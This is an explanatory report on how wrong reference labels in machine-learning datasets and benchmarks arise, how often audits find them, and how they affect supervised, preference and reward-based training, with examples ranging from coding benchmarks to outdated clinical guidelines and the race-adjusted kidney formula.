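# Training on wrong reference data: how errors in trusted labels spread and how they are found

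## What a trusted reference is and how training uses it

Machine-learning models learn many of their skills from examples that somebody has already answered, such as a photograph labeled "cat" or a medical question with a doctor's reply. The answer attached to an example is called its reference, gold label or ground truth. Training treats the reference as correct by definition and adjusts the model so that its output matches the reference more often. Researchers also use references to test finished models.

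Computer science took the term "ground truth" from remote sensing, where people have used it since the 1960s. There it meant a measurement taken at ground level, rather than an interpretation of an image taken from far above. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) explains that in machine learning the term now covers any information developers assume to be true, whether or not anyone has checked it by direct observation. Curated reference sets contain mistakes, at rates that vary considerably between sets.

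### Who makes references

Paid crowds supply references for tasks that need only ordinary knowledge. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked pictures for ImageNet, a photograph collection behind much of the progress in image recognition. They judged whether a picture showed a given thing, and it went into the set if enough of them agreed. Harder tasks need specialists. Högberg and colleagues describe experienced neurologists who spent hours painting regions onto images of brain slices. Developers then used the painted images as the true values.

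Institutions and publishers also supply references, often without intending to. A widely used benchmark for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones takes its labels from an Audubon Society field guide. Mushrooms of unknown edibility went into the poisonous class, which is a sensible rule for foragers. But no record survives of which mushrooms these were, so a "poisonous" label may mean either that the mushroom is dangerous or that its edibility was unknown. Clinical guidelines enter training data in a similar way, as do public code repositories, whose maintainers wrote their tests and fixes for their own purposes.

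Companies that train language models buy much of their human data from specialised vendors. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), buyer and vendor agree on long written instructions that cover many corner cases, the data arrive in weekly batches, and the buyer expects to discard a good part of the early batches for poor quality. Lambert also reports that, as of 2026, no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them, so an outsider who suspects a mistake in such data usually cannot trace it.

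Models now write many references. For example, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open family of language models, include synthetic examples with long passages of reasoning (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The mathematics of training is the same whoever wrote the answer, but human references deserve separate attention because people trust them. Radiologists disagree with one another about the same image, and one radiologist may read it differently the second time. Yet developers generally assume that an expert labeller is both an oracle and a neutral sensor, as Högberg and colleagues put it.

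Disagreement with a reference doesn't necessarily mean that the reference is wrong. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) objects to the usual practice of assuming that each item has one true label and treating all disagreement among annotators as noise, since some questions have several defensible answers. Högberg and colleagues argue more broadly that every ground truth results from choices that could have been made differently. In one of their examples, a classifier that learned to map 14 terrain types on the surface of Mars reached 74% accuracy. After the investigators sorted the same pixels into 5 coarser types, a new classifier reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on the map's purpose.

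That is a fair point, but a reference can still be wrong. Once someone has specified the question, evidence from outside the dataset can settle many answers. Here, a reference is wrong when that evidence contradicts it. This definition excludes matters of taste.

### Three uses of a reference

The simplest way to use a trusted reference is to train a model to imitate it. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and these probabilities together give the probability of a whole reply. Developers first train the model on a vast body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, curated set. In supervised fine-tuning, they take a prompt with its reference reply and adjust the model to make that reply more probable. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this stage as next-token prediction on pairs of prompts and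 responses. The prompt's tokens do not count towards the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, so the model learns from the reply alone. The model generates no replies of its own at this stage. An image classifier learns to output "cat" in much the same way, with a one-word reply. Both are examples of likelihood training, a general term for methods that raise the probability of the reference.

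Contrastive training raises a model's score for one item relative to another. For language models, the data are usually preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response that somebody marked as better, and a rejected response. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, trains on these pairs without first building a separate model to score responses.

In this kind of training, a reference can serve as the preferred answer in a comparison. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), as *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes it, the human reference is always the chosen response and the model's own attempt is always the rejected one. This assumes that the human answer is always better. The paper that introduced the method, *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), acknowledges that a fixed set of human answers limits the model's performance.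 The harm is greater when the human answer is wrong and the model's attempt is right, because the correct answer is then marked as rejected in the training data.

A gold label is meant to be correct, but the chosen response in an ordinary preference pair only has to be better than the rejected one. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often not correct in absolute terms, since both responses may be wrong. In mathematics, however, developers can build pairs automatically by choosing a response that matches the known answer and rejecting one that does not, so the chosen response is only as accurate as the answer key.

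The last use of a trusted reference is as an answer key for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier checks each answer and gives it a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and the verifier extracts the final number from the model's working and checks whether it equals 77. For code, the verifier runs unit tests, such as a check that a Fibonacci function returns 55 for the input 10.

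Lambert was on the team that coined the name RLVR, and recalls that they originally planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". Verifiable rewards differ slightly from ground truth, since a unit test can accept many correct programs when there is no single true answer. This report still treats the tests as references, because if their writer had typed 54 instead of 55, every correct program would score zero.

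In this last use, the model doesn't need to see the reference, which affects it only through the score. According to Lambert, developers usually train on instruction data for only one or two passes, whereas RLVR can reuse the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

A single model often goes through all of these stages. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Think, the family's reasoning model, with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR, and saw gains at each stage. If a mistaken source contributes to more than one of a model's datasets, its errors could therefore reach the model more than once.

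### Random error, systematic error and flip rate

Survey researchers and psychologists have long treated an answer as a measurement with an error attached. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, carry the idea over to labelling and split the error into parts:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the label annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu_j$ is the true label. The other terms are errors: $\beta_j$ comes from the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ from the annotator's lasting habits and gaps in knowledge, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ from momentary circumstances such as fatigue.

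A random error is a wrong reference that nobody could predict from the input. In an example from Chew and colleagues, an annotator correctly marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth as true, but another time marks the same claim as false because they are tired or distracted.

A systematic error recurs predictably on a certain kind of input, so a model can learn it. For example, an annotator who lacks medical knowledge marks as false the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures, both times they label it. If this annotator labels all the medical claims in a dataset, the errors will be concentrated in that topic, and a model can learn them as if they were medical facts. A second annotator will usually catch a slip caused by fatigue, but is much less likely to catch a misunderstanding that both annotators share.

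Researchers who study label noise, their term for wrong labels in training data, classify errors slightly differently, by what the chance of an error depends on. In the simpler models, according to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), it depends only on the true label. A table called a transition matrix then describes the errors fully. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an item of true class $i$ carries the label $j$. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that these models treat every member of a class as equally likely to be mislabelled.

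More realistic models of label error let the chance of an error vary with the input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one. These errors can be random or systematic. If people reading blurry films err in both directions about equally, we can predict which films will attract errors but not the direction of each error, and a model trained on their labels mostly learns to give less confident answers on blurry films. If the readers keep missing the same faint fracture, the model learns to miss it too.

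The flip rate is the share of labels or preference pairs that are reversed. If someone compares 100 pairs of replies and clicks the wrong button on 6 of them, the flip rate is 6%. Developers seldom know the flip rate of their own data. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes a known flip rate in its analysis, but in practice tunes it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on data held out from training.

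A flip rate is also an average, so it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If 50 of 1,000 medical questions have wrong references, the rate is 5% whether the errors are scattered typing mistakes or affect the 50 questions in the set that depend on one outdated guideline. In the second case, every reference on that subject is wrong.

### "Reference model" means the starting model

Researchers also use the word "reference" in an unrelated sense. Fine-tuning begins from an existing model, and many methods keep a frozen copy of that model to measure how far the new one has moved from it. Researchers call this copy the reference model or reference policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained). The copy is not an authority on what is correct, so this report calls it the starting model.

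Both senses can appear in a single formula. The training objective in *DéjàQ* (2026) rewards answers that pass a check, for instance against the ground truth, and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where the subscript refers to the starting model rather than the ground-truth answer. *NeMo-Aligner* mentions human ground-truth responses and a frozen "reference policy" within a few lines of each other. In *VerifyBench* (2025), by contrast, a "reference-based" reward depends on the ground-truth answer.

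### One wrong reference, followed through training

Suppose a prompt asks for the first-choice drug for some condition. The reference answer is drug A, which follows a guideline that its publisher has since withdrawn. The correct answer today is drug B. Drug C is wrong for reasons unrelated to the guideline. Before training on this example, the model gives A a probability of 0.1, B 0.6 and C 0.3, so about six in ten of its answers would be right.

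| Answer | Standing today | Probability before training | When training imitates | When training compares | When training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Out of date, but the reference | 0.1 | The text to imitate | Chosen | Reward 1 |
| B | Correct | 0.6 | Absent from the data | Rejected, if paired with A | Reward 0 |
| C | Wrong | 0.3 | Absent from the data | Rejected, if paired with A | Reward 0 |

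Real replies run to many tokens and have countless alternatives, but this example uses three single-step answers so that the sums can be done by hand. The model starts out favoring the correct answer, B, as it might if its earlier training text included newer medical advice, so the reference contradicts something the model mostly gets right. If B had started at 0.01, training on the wrong reference could have lowered its probability only slightly.

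In the comparison column, A could be paired with either B or C. A pair that prefers A to B is clearly reversed. A pair that prefers A to C ranks one wrong answer above another. If the two are equally bad, it is hard to call the preference flipped, but it still promotes A. The answer key gives both B and C zero reward. The error is also systematic, because a guideline applies to many related questions and other references in the same set probably repeat its advice.

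How does each method affect the model's initial 0.6 on B? Could developers tell that A is wrong from anything they see during training, such as a loss that doesn't fall or an odd pattern in the rewards?

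## How often curated references are wrong

Published error rates for curated references range from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to more than 60% for a set of database queries. The true rates differ because some references are much harder to write than others, but the published rates also depend on what each auditor counted as an error and which items they checked.

### Kinds of error

Some references are wrong because the annotator made a slip. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found an example in Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark for turning questions in everyday language into SQL database queries (text-to-SQL). One question asks for the weather around a point at latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5. The mapping function in the reference query expects the longitude first, but the annotator put the latitude first.

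An error can stay in a dataset long after its source has fixed it. SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, grades a model's code with tests that software maintainers wrote for their own projects. In one project, flipt, the operator "is not one of" once behaved like "is one of". The maintainers later fixed this, but the benchmark had copied the earlier tests, according to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post from February 2026. Those tests expect a program to return "false" when it checks whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so a correct program fails.

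Other references are wrong because their writer misunderstood the subject. Annotators of BIRD, another text-to-SQL benchmark, noted that "Grades 1 through 12 means K-12", although K-12 also includes kindergarten. Jin and colleagues found the same misreading in three questions, which makes it a systematic error. Experts do this too. A question in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, concerns speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asks for the expected acceptance rate when one model plays both roles. The answer key had "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, corrected this to exactly 1, because the rule accepts a token $t$ with probability

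$$r = \min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}(t)}{P_{\text{draft}}(t)}\right)$$

and the two probabilities are equal when the models are identical.

In many cases the question is at fault. One BIRD question asks for the "Doctor's diagnosis", but two tables in the database have a diagnosis column and nothing indicates which to use. A question can also omit a condition that the answer depends on. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task taken from a code change that fixed three separate bugs in the mathematics library SymPy. The task description mentions only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed that bug and still failed.

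An answer key can be too narrow even when its answer is right. In seven Spider 2.0-Snow questions, the evaluator rejects any result that still contains quotation marks, a requirement not stated in the questions. Tests can also reject correct work. One task in SWE-bench Verified is to improve the handling of Python type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation` because the original programmer wrote one, so a working solution that uses a different name crashes before the tests can run.

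Tests can also be too loose. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes another flipt task, which asks for a new cache layer. The tests cover only error cases, so a function that stores nothing and one that always reports failure both pass.

Finally, people may disagree about the right label. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) asked crowd workers about suspicious labels in IMDB, a set of film reviews marked positive or negative. They recorded 725 label errors, but in 552 of these cases no majority of the workers agreed on an answer, so it is hard to call the original label wrong. When a question is ambiguous, the reference may be one of two defensible answers, but training still treats the other as a mistake.

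### Labels for images, text and sound

Northcutt and colleagues made the first systematic count of label errors across ten widely used test sets. They first used confident learning, an algorithm that flags labels that are unlikely given a trained classifier's predictions. Five workers then reviewed each flagged label, or a random sample of the flagged labels in the two largest sets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

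The label error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets. It was lowest for the MNIST handwritten digits, at 0.15%, and was 5.8% for ImageNet and 10.1% for the QuickDraw sketches. These figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had not flagged.

The ImageNet figure also combines different kinds of error. Of the 2,916 errors, workers agreed on the algorithm's alternative label in 1,428 cases. They judged that both labels fit the image in 597 cases and that neither did in 293, and they reached no majority in 598. About 2.9% of the 50,000 images therefore have a label with a clear replacement, half the reported error rate.

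In object detection, the reference is a set of boxes drawn around every object in a picture, and annotators can miss objects. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had experts search for objects without a box in all 500 Cityscapes validation images and in random samples of 600 images each from COCO, Pascal VOC and KITTI. The original annotations lacked boxes for 11% of the objects in Cityscapes, 13% in COCO, 19% in Pascal VOC and 42% in KITTI.

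KITTI's rate is so high partly because the experts counted every visible object, including those in regions that the dataset's makers had marked "don't care". In a separate comparison, Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated whole datasets and found that the boxes missing from KITTI came to 57.4% of the original number of boxes. When they counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class nearly all annotators agreed on, the figure fell to 2.4%. Whether KITTI is badly flawed thus depends on whether its user cares about small, distant cars. Boxes with the wrong class were rare under either count, at 2.6% or less in all four datasets.

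### Questions written by experts

Expert authorship and review do not guarantee a low error rate. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems, many of which take a specialist hours or days. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, but second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

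That estimate turned out to be far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's page for its benchmark, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the set. In June, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the group corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more, or 42% in total. The error rate was no higher in the hardest tier, where 19 of 50 problems were affected. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Scores rose for all models after the corrections, and their ranking stayed similar.

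A random sample can still badly underestimate the error rate, because random selection makes the checked problems representative but doesn't help reviewers notice mistakes. If 42% of problems are flawed and a second reviewer catches one flaw in eight, the measured rate is about 5%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Epoch AI added problems between the reviews, but the added problems alone can hardly explain an eightfold difference. The 42% also counts every problem that needed a repair, whether to the answer or to the wording.

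Zhai and colleagues reviewed the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question's wording, final answer and worked explanation separately, several AI models attempted it eight times, and a second group of experts decided what to do with it. The team kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left the other 689 as uncertain because it lacked the expertise or outside evidence to settle them.

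Among the mathematics questions that did not pass the first review, experts found 37% of the answers and 66% of the explanations wrong, so some revisions changed only an explanation, which has no effect on scoring. In engineering and the humanities, the reviewers mostly could not tell whether an answer was right. We therefore cannot conclude that 73% of the exam's answers were wrong.

The tested models' scores give a better estimate. After the revision, GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 percentage points on the text-only questions overall and 38.04 points on the questions whose wording or answer the team had changed. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up 9.95/38.04, or about 26%, of the set, and Gemini 3 Pro's scores give the same share. So about a quarter of the exam had a defect that could affect grading, and some of the uncertain questions may have one too. The size of the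 gains is less informative because the reviewers had used AI models' answers as evidence when looking for errors.

The text-to-SQL benchmarks have the highest error rates. Jin and colleagues had an AI agent test each reference query against its database. Two of the four researchers then independently checked every example the agent flagged, and all four settled any disagreements together. They also looked for similar mistakes elsewhere in the same databases and added errors that an earlier audit had found. In BIRD Mini-Dev, 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) had at least one error, although BIRD's makers had used double-blind annotation followed by expert review. The earlier audit had found errors in 32% of the examples, so here too a more thorough search raised the rate. In Spider 2.0-Snow, 76 of the 121 examples with public reference queries (62.8%) had at least one error.

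Jin and colleagues also drew 100 examples at random from BIRD's full development set of 1,534 and corrected 48 of them. The share of the full set that needs correcting is probably between 38% and 58%. They corrected the reference query in 41 of the 100, and most of the other changes were to the questions or the background notes. The corrections reordered the leaderboard, with an agent called CHESS rising from 62% to 81% on the sample and from seventh place to a tie for first.

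### Reading a rate from a targeted sample

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 coding tasks that passed a 2024 review in which three software engineers read each candidate task. In February 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, limited to 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found material flaws in 59.4%, or about 82. About 49 had tests that required a particular implementation, 26 had tests for features not mentioned in the task description, and 7 had other problems.

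The figure of 59.4% describes only the 138 tasks. Suppose a set has $N$ items, auditors check $n$ of them and find $k$ flawed. Then the true rate $r$ for the whole set satisfies

$$\frac{k}{N} \le r \le \frac{k + (N - n)}{N}$$

The lower limit assumes that all the unchecked items are sound, and the upper limit assumes that they are all flawed. If the engineers in OpenAI's audit judged correctly, the limits for SWE-bench Verified are 82/500 and 444/500, or about 16% and 89%. The upper limit is so high that it rules out very little.

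The true rate of tests that reject correct work is probably near the lower bound. o3 consistently solved the other 362 tasks, so their tests accept at least one solution. This argument is a little weaker if the model has seen the original fix, because it can then pass even an unreasonable test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's auditors had judged almost impossible. In one task, the model recalled a parameter from release notes, though the task description never required it.

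However, a sample of failed tasks can badly undercount loose tests, because a task that accepts wrong solutions is easy to pass and so seldom appears in the sample. The LessWrong post describes an audit, done with Claude, of 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks, in which loose tests were among the most common problems.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit of its 731 public tasks. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, while five engineers per task reviewed the same tasks separately. Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, later went through the whole set and released a repaired version. They also mention a parallel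 repair by another team, which started from problems that users and outside auditors had reported. The counts for the same 731 tasks differ greatly:

| Check | What it counted | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel repair, in Dan and colleagues | Reported tasks that the team refined | 102 | 14% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken tasks among the 286 flagged | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | Broken tasks among the 286 flagged | 249 | 34% |
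| Dan and colleagues, all changes | Tasks repaired or removed for any reason | 480 | 66% |
| Dan and colleagues, narrower count | Unstated requirements, contradictions and insufficient tests | 190 | 26% |

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Of Dan and colleagues' 480 tasks, 247 had defects in the grading setup or the software environment. Many of the repairs to these tasks only narrowed a script that had run a whole project's tests when a few would do. Another 22 tasks gave away part of the solution, and 21 were classed as "miscellaneous". The remaining 190 had the sort of defect OpenAI was looking for, and their share of 26% is close to OpenAI's 27%. The two teams may not have picked the same tasks, so the match could partly be luck. Dan and colleagues didn't change any of the reference solutions, since the faults they repaired were in the instructions and the grading.

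### From test sets to training sets

Most of these figures are for test sets, which are smaller than training sets and get more scrutiny because published scores depend on them. Exceptions include KITTI, where Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated training images, and Pascal VOC, where they covered both training and validation images.

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest check of training references for coding. They collected 21,099 tasks from three public training sets and ran each task's tests on the code before and after the reference fix. They removed the 15% of tasks whose tests would not run or could not distinguish the two versions. An AI agent then examined the remaining 17,861 tasks. To check whether a task's tests were sound, it wrote alternative solutions and scored them with the program that gives rewards during training.

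In 52.5% of those tasks, the agent judged that the tests did not match the problem description. This includes 30% whose tests gave full reward to a plausible but wrong solution. The other mismatched tests were too strict or checked the wrong thing. The reference fix failed to solve the problem in only 5.2% of the tasks. The error rate of the same data therefore depends heavily on whether a developer trains a model to imitate the fixes or rewards it for passing the tests. These figures are based on an AI agent's judgments, although for the 30% it had to produce a wrong solution that actually earned the reward.

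For preference data the evidence is weaker. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a software package based on confident learning, over five public preference datasets:

| Preference dataset | Who judged the responses | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
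| UltraFeedback | An AI model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These figures, which Pan and colleagues call estimated noise ratios, are the shares of labels that the software flagged as suspicious. Nobody reviewed the flagged labels by hand. When Northcutt and colleagues had people review similar flags, about half were errors on average. The share ranged from 15% to 90% across individual datasets, so no single correction factor can convert the share of flagged labels into an error rate.

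The two highest figures may be largely due to the method. Pan and colleagues' approach scores each response separately, whereas the annotators of HH-RLHF compared two responses. A decent answer may be rejected when paired with a better one but preferred when paired with a worse one, and a classifier that sees only single responses cannot predict such results well. If it did no better than chance, it would disagree with about half the labels even if every annotator had chosen carefully. Some of the flagged preferences are also matters of taste, where neither choice is an error.

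If the same people labelled a test set and its training set by the same procedure, the two error rates should be similar. Northcutt and colleagues found indirect evidence for this in ImageNet. On mislabelled test images, larger models agreed with the wrong label more often than smaller models did, and with the corrected label less often. The models had not trained on those images, so they had most likely learned these errors from training labels with the same mistakes.

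When two datasets were made by different procedures, the kinds of error in one are a better guide to the other than its error rate is. SWE-bench Pro and the training tasks that Liu and colleagues checked both take their tests from changes to public software projects. A maintainer writes such a test after the fix, to confirm that the fix works, and has no reason to make the test accept other solutions or catch every wrong one. As a result, both sets contain some tests that are too strict and some that are too loose. But the 42% error rate in FrontierMath is a poor guide to the rate in a training set of school arithmetic, where checking an answer takes seconds.

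A training set's error rate can also rise after its makers have finished it, because developers often drop problems that a model already solves. Suppose 50 of 1,000 problems have a wrong answer key, and the model solves 80% of the other 950. Dropping the solved problems leaves 190 sound ones and, if the model never gives a key's wrong answer, all 50 with wrong keys. This raises the error rate from 5% to 21%. Liu and colleagues' training system also retires problems that the model repeatedly fails. That should remove many references that cause correct work to be marked wrong, but it also removes the hardest sound problems.

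## Official standards that have gone out of date

An annotator can copy an official answer accurately and still produce a wrong reference if the standard behind it is out of date or measures the wrong thing. Drug A in the earlier example is one such reference, since it came from a guideline that has been withdrawn.

### Why annotators agree on the wrong answer

Developers often check labels by asking two people to label the same items and counting how often they agree. This check misses errors that both people share, including any in the guideline they follow. The measurement equation from Chew and colleagues shows why. If a standard is wrong about item $j$, everyone who applies it is wrong in the same way, so the error behaves like the item's own term, $\beta_j$. Subtracting one annotator's label from the other's gives

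$$Y_{1j} - Y_{2j} = (\rho_1 - \rho_2) + (\sigma_{1j} - \sigma_{2j})$$

The true label and the standard's error both cancel out. The amount of disagreement therefore tells us nothing about whether the standard is right.

Suppose two annotators answer yes-or-no questions from a guideline, and each independently misreads it 5% of the time. They agree when both read it correctly or both misread it, which happens in $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of cases. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, Cohen's kappa, a score that corrects for agreement by chance, is $(0.905 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.81$, which is rated "almost perfect" on a widely used scale. If the guideline is out of date on a fifth of the questions, agreement and kappa stay the same, but each annotator's accuracy falls from 95% to $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05$, or 77%.

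Hiring more annotators doesn't correct errors in the guideline. A majority vote removes individual misreadings, so the labels match the guideline more closely, including the fifth of it that is wrong.

### How long clinical guidelines last

Estimates of a guideline's lifespan depend on whether researchers follow whole documents or single recommendations. For whole documents, *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* cites Shekelle and colleagues, who reviewed 17 US guidelines and estimated that about half were outdated after 5.8 years. An analysis of guidelines from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, estimated a median lifespan of five years.

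Individual recommendations can expire much sooner. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 recommendations in 26 NICE guidelines on COVID-19, for which staff searched for new evidence every week. The median lifespan was 739 days overall, 335 for advice on drugs and 775 for advice on other treatments. COVID-19 research moved unusually fast, though, and because the updates included small edits such as new hyperlinks, these figures don't measure how soon the advice became wrong.

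Expired advice is often still right. Researchers who rechecked 113 recommendations from Spain's national guidelines estimated that 92% were still valid after one year and 78% after four. They judged that 25 needed updating, but new studies reversed the direction of only one, on drug treatment for depression. Most of the new studies changed the quality of the evidence behind a recommendation. A developer who finds that a fifth of a dataset rests on expired advice therefore needs to recheck that fifth, but probably only a small part of it is wrong.

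Replacements also arrive slowly, so a guideline can remain official for years after it has fallen behind the evidence. *Updated recommendations* found a median of 7.2 years between versions for nine partially updated NICE guidelines. In Colombia, reviewers classed 425 of 958 recommendations (44%) as outdated, according to *Developing a strategy for identifying recommendations prioritized for implementation*. The share was 54% for recommendations from the country's health ministry and 29% for those from the World Health Organization.

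### Old medical advice in language models

Two teams have tested whether language models give outdated medical answers. For *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected the abstracts of Cochrane Collaboration reviews published from 2000 to January 2024. Cochrane pools the evidence on medical questions and often updates its reviews. The team had a language model turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The verdict had changed for 512 of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. Two annotators, one a physician, checked and corrected all 512 by hand.

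One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers wanted larger trials before deciding. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small. The 2011 verdict fairly described the evidence at the time, but it is now wrong as a reference.

Vladika and colleagues gave eight models the 512 questions with no date or other context, then graded the same answers against both the old and the new verdicts. They used the F1 score, which is higher when a model finds more of the questions that belong to each verdict and wrongly assigns fewer others to it.

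| Model | F1 against old verdicts | F1 against new verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 |

Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the new ones. Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight rely on outdated knowledge, but the scores are weak evidence for this. Random guessing among the three verdicts would score about 33 on either set, and most of the models scored close to that.

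The gaps may also reflect a tendency to answer cautiously. "Not enough information" is the old verdict for 237 questions but the new verdict for only 160. A model with no medical knowledge that always gave this answer would score 21 against the old verdicts and 16 against the new ones, a slightly larger gap than Qwen's.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built their benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, from clinical guidelines. They used language models to link successive guidelines by the same organisation on the same topic, extract the differences and write 721 multiple-choice questions. Each question names a guideline and its year, so the same question can be used to test knowledge of either version. The answer choices are the newer recommendation, the older one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

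When the question named the newer guideline, the models answered correctly 45% to 71% of the time. When it named the older one, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of that level, depending on the model. In the best case, search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on the older guidelines from 38% to 52%, but in another case they lowered its accuracy on the newer ones by three percentage points.

Vladika and colleagues asked undated questions, as a patient would, and found that most models' default answers were closer to the old advice. Guan and colleagues tested whether models could recall a particular version of the advice on request, and found that every model did better on the new versions. The two results are compatible because the tests differ. A model that had forgotten all the old advice would fail Guan's historical questions but might still serve patients well.

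The wrong answers in TempoMed-Bench are more informative about harm. When the question named the newer guideline, GPT-5 chose the older recommendation 15% of the time and the other two wrong answers a combined 3% of the time. This may be partly because a real former recommendation is more plausible than an invented wrong answer, but the gap suggests that the model retains the old advice.

Both teams also found that models do worse on more recent medical knowledge. Guan and colleagues found that performance declined gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. They suggest that newer advice appears less often in training text. Vladika and colleagues found some support for this in OLMo 2's open training data, where the titles of older Cochrane reviews appeared more often than those of newer ones.

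Neither team compared a model trained on outdated references with one trained on current references, so we can't tell from their results how much of the old advice came from curated answers and how much from ordinary text. The benchmarks' answer keys can also go out of date. Some of the "up-to-date" guidelines in TempoMed-Bench date from as early as 2008, and Guan and colleagues say that their chains of versions are incomplete.

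### A kidney formula that was withdrawn

Doctors seldom measure kidney function directly, because the test requires infusing a chemical and tracking how fast the body clears it. They usually estimate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The result is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a higher value means healthier kidneys.

For years, the common formulas also included race. For a Black patient, this term raised the reported value by 15.9% in one formula, CKD-EPI, and by 21.2% in another, MDRD, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*. The difference could decide when a patient joined the queue for a new kidney. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time once their eGFR is 20 or below. If $x$ is the CKD-EPI value without the race term,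 a Black patient missed the cut-off whenever

$$x \le 20 < 1.159x, \quad \text{that is,} \quad 17.3 < x \le 20$$

A Black patient whose eGFR was 18 before the race adjustment received a reported value of 20.9 and built up no waiting time, while a patient of another race with the same creatinine, age and sex did. Comparing laboratories' results could not have exposed the problem, because any two laboratories that put the same numbers into the same formula get the same result.

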